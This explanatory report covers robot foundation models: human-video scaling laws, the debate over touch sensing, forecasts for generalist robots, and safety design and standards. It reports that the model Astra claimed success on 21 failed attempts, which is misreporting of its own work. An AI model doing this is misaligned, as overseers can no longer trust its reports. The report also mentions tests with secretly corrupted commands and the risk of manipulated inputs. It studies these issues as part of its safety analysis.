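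The boldest claim for human video comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), which announced its world action model DYNA-2 in August. The company pretrained it on more than a million hours of first-person video, equal to about 170 years of waking life, and says it has found the first true scaling law in robotics based entirely on human data. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size or its amount of training data. In its simplest form,

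error = c × N^(−α)

where N is the number of hours and c and α are constants fitted to the results.

The fitted curves described by gmagazine imply that increasing the training data from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours cut the model's prediction error by about 12% on human recordings (α of roughly 0.02) and about 39% on recordings of robots it had not trained on (α of roughly 0.07). If the same curves held up to ten million hours, the errors would fall by another 4% and 15%, respectively. The improvement on robot data suggests that some of what the model learned from human hands also applies to robots.

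NVIDIA found a similar pattern with human video. From 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, its model's error on unseen human recordings fell almost exactly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of hours, and the robot's performance rose. However, both laws are based on few data points, since NVIDIA compared five amounts of data and Dyna Robotics four.

Prediction error is also different from failure at a task. topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, gives DYNA-2's results on 14 tasks after further training on robot data. (The "zero robot frames" of the title applies only to pretraining.)

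| Hours of human video | Score on 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

The overall score rose with every increase in data, but the last gain of eight points may have come mostly from one task. If the lockbox was one of the 14 tasks and the score is a plain average, its jump from 0% to 90% added 6.4 points, and the other 13 tasks improved very little on average.

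A simple model shows how a smooth fall in error can produce such a jump. Suppose that a job needs ten alignments, each of which works only if the gripper is within one millimetre of the right position, and that the gripper's errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the position error | One alignment succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 38% | under 0.01% |
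| 1 mm | 68% | 2% |
| 0.5 mm | 95.4% | 63% |

Halving the error from 2 to 1 millimetre would barely change the success rate for the whole job, but halving it again would raise the rate enough to look like a breakthrough. So a developer who sees 0% success at three dataset sizes can't conclude that more data will never help.

The developer can't conclude that it will, either. The error in a scaling law is an average over everything the model predicts, and the tip of a key fills only a tiny part of each image, so a model could lower its average error just by getting better at predicting background objects such as curtains. If success depends on something the video doesn't contain, such as how hard to turn the key, the error could keep falling while the robot still failed every time. A scaling law gives some reason to expect better predictions from more data of the same kind, but it can't be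 used to predict which task will work next.

Dyna Robotics claims in a corrected version of its announcement that DYNA-2 transfers across fixed arms, humanoid prototypes and dexterous hands, and that it can learn new tasks with hours of local fine-tuning. Outsiders would find this hard to check because, according to gmagazine, the company has not announced public weights or an API.

### The missing sense of touch

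In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argues that a system learning to handle objects from video alone is learning from the wrong data, so more video would not solve the problem. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, after engineers had already worked out which parts of each signal to keep, because people needed to hear, see or read things at a distance. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and replaying touch.

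His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

Brooks also questions what robots learn. Most policies map the current sensor readings to the next action, while people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. Brooks has a commercial interest in the dispute, though that is no reason to dismiss his argument. His company builds wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

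The best reply is that robots have become fairly dexterous without a sense of touch like ours. Ai and colleagues list only camera images and joint positions among π0.7's sensor readings, yet π0.7 peels vegetables, slices a courgette and makes espresso. Joint positions can reveal some force. If the controller commands a gripper to move down five millimetres and it stops after two, something is probably pushing back. People can also manage with little touch. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, and the people who steer robots by remote control feel little or nothing through the robot's fingers, so whatever they can demonstrate must be possible mostly by sight.

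This reply counters the claim that robots need human-like touch for any useful dexterity, but it is less convincing for the hardest jobs. Brooks accepts that folding towels and T-shirts needs little touch, because a person can see whether the grip is good. The woman had practised with normal fingertips all her life and could still feel with the rest of her hand. Current robots also fail with bottle caps and tight-fitting pegs, as we would expect if Brooks is right, though clumsy grippers and slow feedback could also cause these failures.

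Developers have begun to collect more than video. Brooks describes equipment from MIT that fixes a robot hand parallel to a person's hand. The person moves both and feels forces at the joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record contact. Figure has since put touch sensors in its robot's fingers. LiberAI's gloves bring human recordings closer to robot data, but the company's announcement mentions only hand poses and paths, not forces. If Brooks is right, the next big improvement should come from recordings that include force and touch, even if they are much shorter than today's video collections.

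### Three forecasts

Some developers expect one broad model to run most robots. Ning Ding, the founder of Nature Will, believes that "general models that can handle every task must exist" (Nature Will, 2026). The company's Natura-1 has 50 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of human recordings, but the company's announcement gives no success rates. Jang argues in *world models for robotics* that models of text and images became capable by learning from what billions of people had produced, so robots need experience on a similar scale.

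The evidence for this forecast includes π0.5's gains from other robots' data, π0.7's results with shirts, and the fall in DYNA-2's error on robots it had not been trained on. The evidence against it is that π0.7's success rate drops when the task or the combination of task and robot is new, and that LiberAI chose to build a robot with human proportions.

A second group expects robots to share a broad understanding of the world but learn motor skills separately for each type of robot. Li, in *Robotics has a scaling law*, writes that video gives robots eyes but not hands. A shared model would supply knowledge of what a plate is, where it belongs and roughly how to carry it, and each type of robot would learn the details of movement from its own data. DreamZero's half-hour of play, V-JEPA 2's 62 hours of robot recordings and DYNA-2's local fine-tuning are all consistent with this view. So is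 the finding that GPT-6 Astra, which needed no robot training for many simple jobs, did better on others with a trained policy. This forecast has the most support at present, partly because it describes how many developers already work. If each type of robot needed only minutes of its own data instead of hours, a buyer might hardly notice the difference between this design and a single broad model.

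The third forecast is that many narrow models will do most of the paid work. The robots at Mercedes-Benz reached 96% at sorting parts into trays, and a factory with one job doesn't need a robot that can do others. Robots' bodies may stay specialized too. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, where two-fingered grippers and suction cups still dominate.

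π0.7 is awkward evidence for this view, because it matched Physical Intelligence's own specialised policies at espresso, laundry and box folding, and got through more laundry and boxes per hour. But some of that skill came from the specialists, whose runs were part of its training data. When the team left out recordings from earlier tests of its policies, π0.7 did worse on all of these tasks. Narrow models could therefore survive as teachers for a general one, or as small, cheap copies of it.

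A fairly simple experiment would help distinguish between the three forecasts. Researchers could give a general model an arm absent from its training data and count how many hours of recordings it needs to match a policy built for that arm alone. If it needed none, the result would support the first forecast, and if it needed an hour, the second. If it still lagged after hundreds of hours, the narrow policy would be the better choice. Repeating the test with buttered plates would show whether the model had learned about more than the arm.

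## How does the choice of design affect safety?

A robot can do harm by succeeding at a task or by failing at it. If someone says "put the plate on the stove" when the plate is plastic and the burner is still hot, a robot that follows the request will melt the plate and may start a fire. To avoid this, it has to know that heat melts plastic. That knowledge won't protect a person if the robot swings the plate into their arm, so the robot also needs a speed limit or a way to be stopped.

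The table compares three designs. Cloud control refers to where the model runs, so a robot with a separate planner may also depend on the cloud.

| | Separate planner and policy | Merged policy on the robot | Frontier model in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing harm | A large planner can recognise hazards, but its instruction may leave them out | Depends on how much knowledge survives robot training and affects movement | Broadest knowledge, but replies may come too late |
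| Inspecting decisions | Readable instructions, unreadable movements | A readable subtask at most | Readable commands and reasons, which can be wrong |
| Limiting force and speed | Checks on instructions and movements | Checks on movements | Checks on movements, preferably on the robot |
| Containing a fault | Engineers can replace or disable one part | A fix can change other behaviour | One fault can reach every connected robot, and so can one fix |
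| Stopping the robot | An onboard stop works without the planner | An onboard stop works without the policy, unless the robot needs the policy to balance | An onboard stop has to work when the connection fails |

### Foreseeing harm

No engineer can list every dangerous combination of objects in a kitchen, but a language model has picked up many of them from text. Google DeepMind tests this knowledge with the ASIMOV benchmark. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) based the benchmark's second version on injury reports from US hospital emergency departments. A Gemini model turned the reports into short scenarios, each with a possible action, and five people answered safety questions about each one. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her immediately.

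The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a limit on what the robot can do. The results below are for the strongest models of September 2025, except for the last row, which gives the range across models. Newer models may do much better.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct |
| Judging whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% correct |
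| Judging how an action would change the risk | 74% correct |
| Judging how severe the likely injury would be after the action | 66% correct |
| Pointing only to objects or places that respect the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models could identify what might go wrong, but they were worse at judging how an action would affect that risk, which a robot has to do when choosing how to act. They were especially poor at accounting for the physical limits of a particular robot. In one test, the models were told that the gripper was a simple clamp that couldn't hold an object if the weight was off to one side. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grip.

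Accuracy was also lower on videos than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones. This makes the choice of design harder, because a model small enough to run on the robot can react sooner but may miss a hazard, while a large model in the cloud may recognise it too late.

Safety depends partly on training. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 further examples of listing every object in the image and checking each one against the limit before answering. The model then had the lowest violation rate of all those they compared, and its written reasoning was half as long.

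None of these tests involved a moving robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) treats safety as a property of the decisions a robot makes while acting, not of its answers about hazards. A planner that knows plastic melts could still send "put the plate on the left burner" to a VLA. A merged policy avoids that handoff, but robot training may have weakened its knowledge of plastic or stopped that knowledge from affecting how the arm moves.

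The newest version of DeepMind's benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing decisions. According to Parada, it tests whether a reasoning model asks for help when it should and whether it refuses unsafe tool calls. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient. A good score doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

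### Inspecting decisions

A separate planner writes its instructions in words, so a person or another program can reject one such as "put the plastic plate on the hot burner" before the robot moves. A language model that controls the robot directly can provide even more text. In EBench, GPT-6 Astra gave a short reason with every command. π0.5 writes down its next subtask, but its movements can't be read in the same way.

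A readable plan can still be based on a mistake about the scene. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real robot dog using a crosshair drawn on its camera image. The model detected a small rubbish bin, confidently described it as left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way, and walked the dog straight into it. One of the dog's legs got caught, and the dog dragged the bin a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it.

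The movement can also be wrong even when the plan is right, because a VLA chooses the path, grip and speed itself. Reports of success are unreliable too. Yao and colleagues found that Astra ended 21 failed attempts by reporting that it had finished, including seven in which it had left the dishwasher door open.

Written reasons are more useful after an accident. The bin incident was easy to explain because the model had written down its mistake. With a merged policy, engineers would have had to work out the cause from the images and movements.

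### Limiting force and speed

Software between the model and the motors can change or block a command. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends placing protective stops, permissions, and hard limits on force and speed below the model, so that safety never depends on the model's judgement alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with reasoning about hazards at the top level and systems such as collision avoidance below it.

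One common type of limit slows the robot as it approaches an obstacle. Let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the smallest gap we will accept. The software requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α sets how quickly the robot may use up the remaining distance. Among the commands that meet this condition, the software picks the one closest to what the policy asked for. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

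Suppose the gripper can move 8 centimetres closer to a saucepan before it reaches the minimum gap, and α is 2 per second. It may approach at no more than 2 × 8 = 16 centimetres a second, so if the policy outputs a speed of 30, the software reduces it to 16. With 1 centimetre left, the limit is 2 centimetres a second. The gripper should never cross the minimum gap around a stationary pan, as long as the distance is measured correctly and the motors can slow down in time.

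The software can do this whether the command comes from a planner, a VLA or a remote frontier model. This kind of safety therefore depends less on whether language and action share a network than on whether there is an independent limit below them.

EBench shows why such limits are necessary. Yao and colleagues examined how Astra moved in all 510 attempts under direct control, including the successful ones. It lost its grip on an object 811 times, in 333 of the attempts. In one attempt, a bowl slipped from one gripper while the other was opening the dishwasher. In another, an apple fell out of reach and Astra kept commanding gripper positions under the table and behind the robot's base. It also hit the table's edge with a jar and then with a spoon.

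Some of its movements were dangerously fast. The next table compares them with the movements that π0.5 made when Astra handed over control.

| Attempts out of 510 with | Astra, direct control | π0.5, while in control |
|---|---|---|
| A wrist turn of at least 90° within 0.8 seconds | 31 | 0 |
| A joint moving faster than about 138° a second | 169 | 59 |

π0.5 carried out about two-thirds of the movement in its attempts. At Astra's rate, that would have meant about 20 attempts with a fast wrist turn, so having less time in control probably doesn't explain the zero. A policy that has learned from people's demonstrations may simply have picked up their calmer way of moving.

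The evidence on dropped objects is less one-sided. When Astra worked with a policy, it lost its grip about 2.2 times per 1,000 steps of holding something, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for the policies. But many of Astra's losses happened while it was deliberately testing a grasp, and excluding those, its rate was 0.9 to 1.0. Dropping an apple during a test lift does little harm, but the same test on a pan of hot oil would be dangerous.

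All of this happened in simulation, but Astra has also damaged a real robot. Limits on speed and workspace would have prevented the fast turns and the attempts to reach under the table. They would not stop harmful acts that are slow and gentle, such as lowering a plastic plate onto a hot burner or handing a child a cup of hot coffee. A speed that is safe for an empty gripper may also be unsafe for one holding a knife.

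A language model can identify hazards that the basic limits don't cover. It could mark a hot burner as forbidden while the robot carries plastic, or the space above a laptop while it carries water, and the lower software could enforce these restrictions. But if the model misses a hazard, the software has no such restriction to enforce. Manipulated inputs can also make language-directed robots act unsafely, which is another reason to keep the basic limits outside the model's control.

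### Containing a fault

If a robot with separate skills handles knives badly, its owner can remove the knife skill and keep the rest. A merged policy has no separate knife skill to remove. Its developer can retrain it, but retraining changes weights that the policy also uses for plates and cups, so the developer has to test those jobs again. But separate designs can also fail when one part hands control to another, as when Astra took control back from a policy and lost its grip on an object.

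A second model can check the first, but only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a planner misses 10% of hazards and the checker also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of hazards. If the checker is a copy of the planner, it may overlook exactly the same ones, and the combined figure could be as high as 10%. Two boxes on a diagram therefore don't always amount to two safeguards.

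Cloud control raises the same problem for whole fleets of robots. Suppose 1,000 robots use the same model, each puts something on a stove once a day, and an update makes the model misjudge hot burners. If the supplier needs six hours to notice and undo the update, about 250 robots will have made the mistake. If the supplier had updated only ten robots first, the expected number would have been two or three. An outage could also leave every robot without instructions at once, and Isola's warning about hackers is more serious when one break-in could affect many machines.

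Running models on the robots doesn't entirely avoid shared faults, because 1,000 copies of one VLA all have the same ones. Those copies may also be harder to fix, since some owners will delay the update, while a cloud supplier can collect reports from every robot and correct the model for all of them within minutes. Which arrangement is safer depends largely on how carefully the supplier releases updates. This argument is based on how software spreads, and there is no record of robot accidents yet to test it against.

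### Stopping the robot

Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

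Delay is one reason for caution. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 16 centimetres in the tenth of a second that a dedicated sensor and controller take to react. In the ASIMOV videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. If a robot stopped that much too late, the person would have walked another 1.2 metres. The language models in Berman and colleagues' tests usually took 5 to 15 seconds to answer a request with one or two images, long enough for the person to walk 8 to 24 metres.

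The basic stop therefore belongs on the robot, in a part that works without the language model. The model can also stop the robot earlier for reasons a distance sensor can't detect, such as a child reaching for the kettle the robot is about to lift.

Stopping is harder for a robot that has to balance. An arm can usually lock its brakes and stay where it is, although it may then trap somebody's hand. A humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing while it sits or kneels down, so the stop depends on its balance controller. In Figure's Helix 02 that controller is a neural network, which makes it difficult to keep learned control entirely out of the safety system.

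### Testing a model with the controller it will use

Berman and colleagues conclude from their robot tests that safety evaluations that test a language model alone understate what it can do once someone connects it to a robot, because the models did much better with a competent low-level controller. Ready-made walking policies are widely available for most commercial robot dogs, so an evaluator should expect a user to have one.

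Evaluators who report a result such as "this model can't control a humanoid" should describe what the model had access to. They should test the model with the best controller that users could realistically obtain, and retest it when someone adds a tool, even one as simple as Anthropic's distance cursor.

Evaluators also have to test how the combination behaves when something goes wrong. One of Berman and colleagues' simulated tasks secretly corrupts the robot's commands to test whether the model detects the drift and corrects for it. Even good parts can work badly together. In the same study, the language models made a VLA worse at familiar tasks by overriding it.

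Developers can also limit a robot's access. Berman and colleagues call for better ways to let a system affect some objects but not others. Developers could let a kitchen robot move plates but not turn on a burner, and the lower-level software could enforce this regardless of the model's output.

### What standards and law require

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance on people working close to robots, including limits on force and pressure when a robot touches someone. It also covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. The standard mostly covers safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed monitoring, and manufacturers can decide how the robot chooses its ordinary movements.

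Those safety functions have to be extremely reliable. Jindal and colleagues name ISO 13849-1, which grades them by Performance Level, as one of the standards that AI systems would have to meet. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per million hours, a tester would need about 3 million hours without a failure. A thousand robots working day and night would take 125 days to reach that total, and the count might have to start again after an update to the model. This reliability is much easier to demonstrate for a simple stop circuit with well-understood components, so manufacturers have a strong reason to keep large models out of safety functions.

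ISO 10218 does not cover homes, and it offers little guidance on machines that fall over when they lose power. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. The new standard has to address the danger created by cutting a robot's power, which older rules mostly did not need to cover.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour". A VLA that only chooses ordinary movements, while a conventional system limits the robot's speed and stops it, would probably not need this assessment. A learned balance controller that has to bring a humanoid safely to rest might need it, although a manufacturer could argue that a network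 whose weights are fixed after sale isn't self-evolving.

The regulation also says that control systems of this kind must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people must be able to correct the machine at all times. These rules suit a robot that sorts car parts, but a robot that does whatever its owner asks has no narrow task, so its maker will have to decide which requests it should refuse and where it may move.

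Cloud control also raises the question of who is responsible. A company can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it changes a machine, even just its software, in a way that the manufacturer didn't plan for and that creates a hazard requiring new protective measures. This could happen to a factory that connects an old robot arm to a frontier model. A robot maker can spare its customers these duties by planning for such connections and updates in its own risk assessment, but the assessment then has to remain valid for models that don't exist yet.
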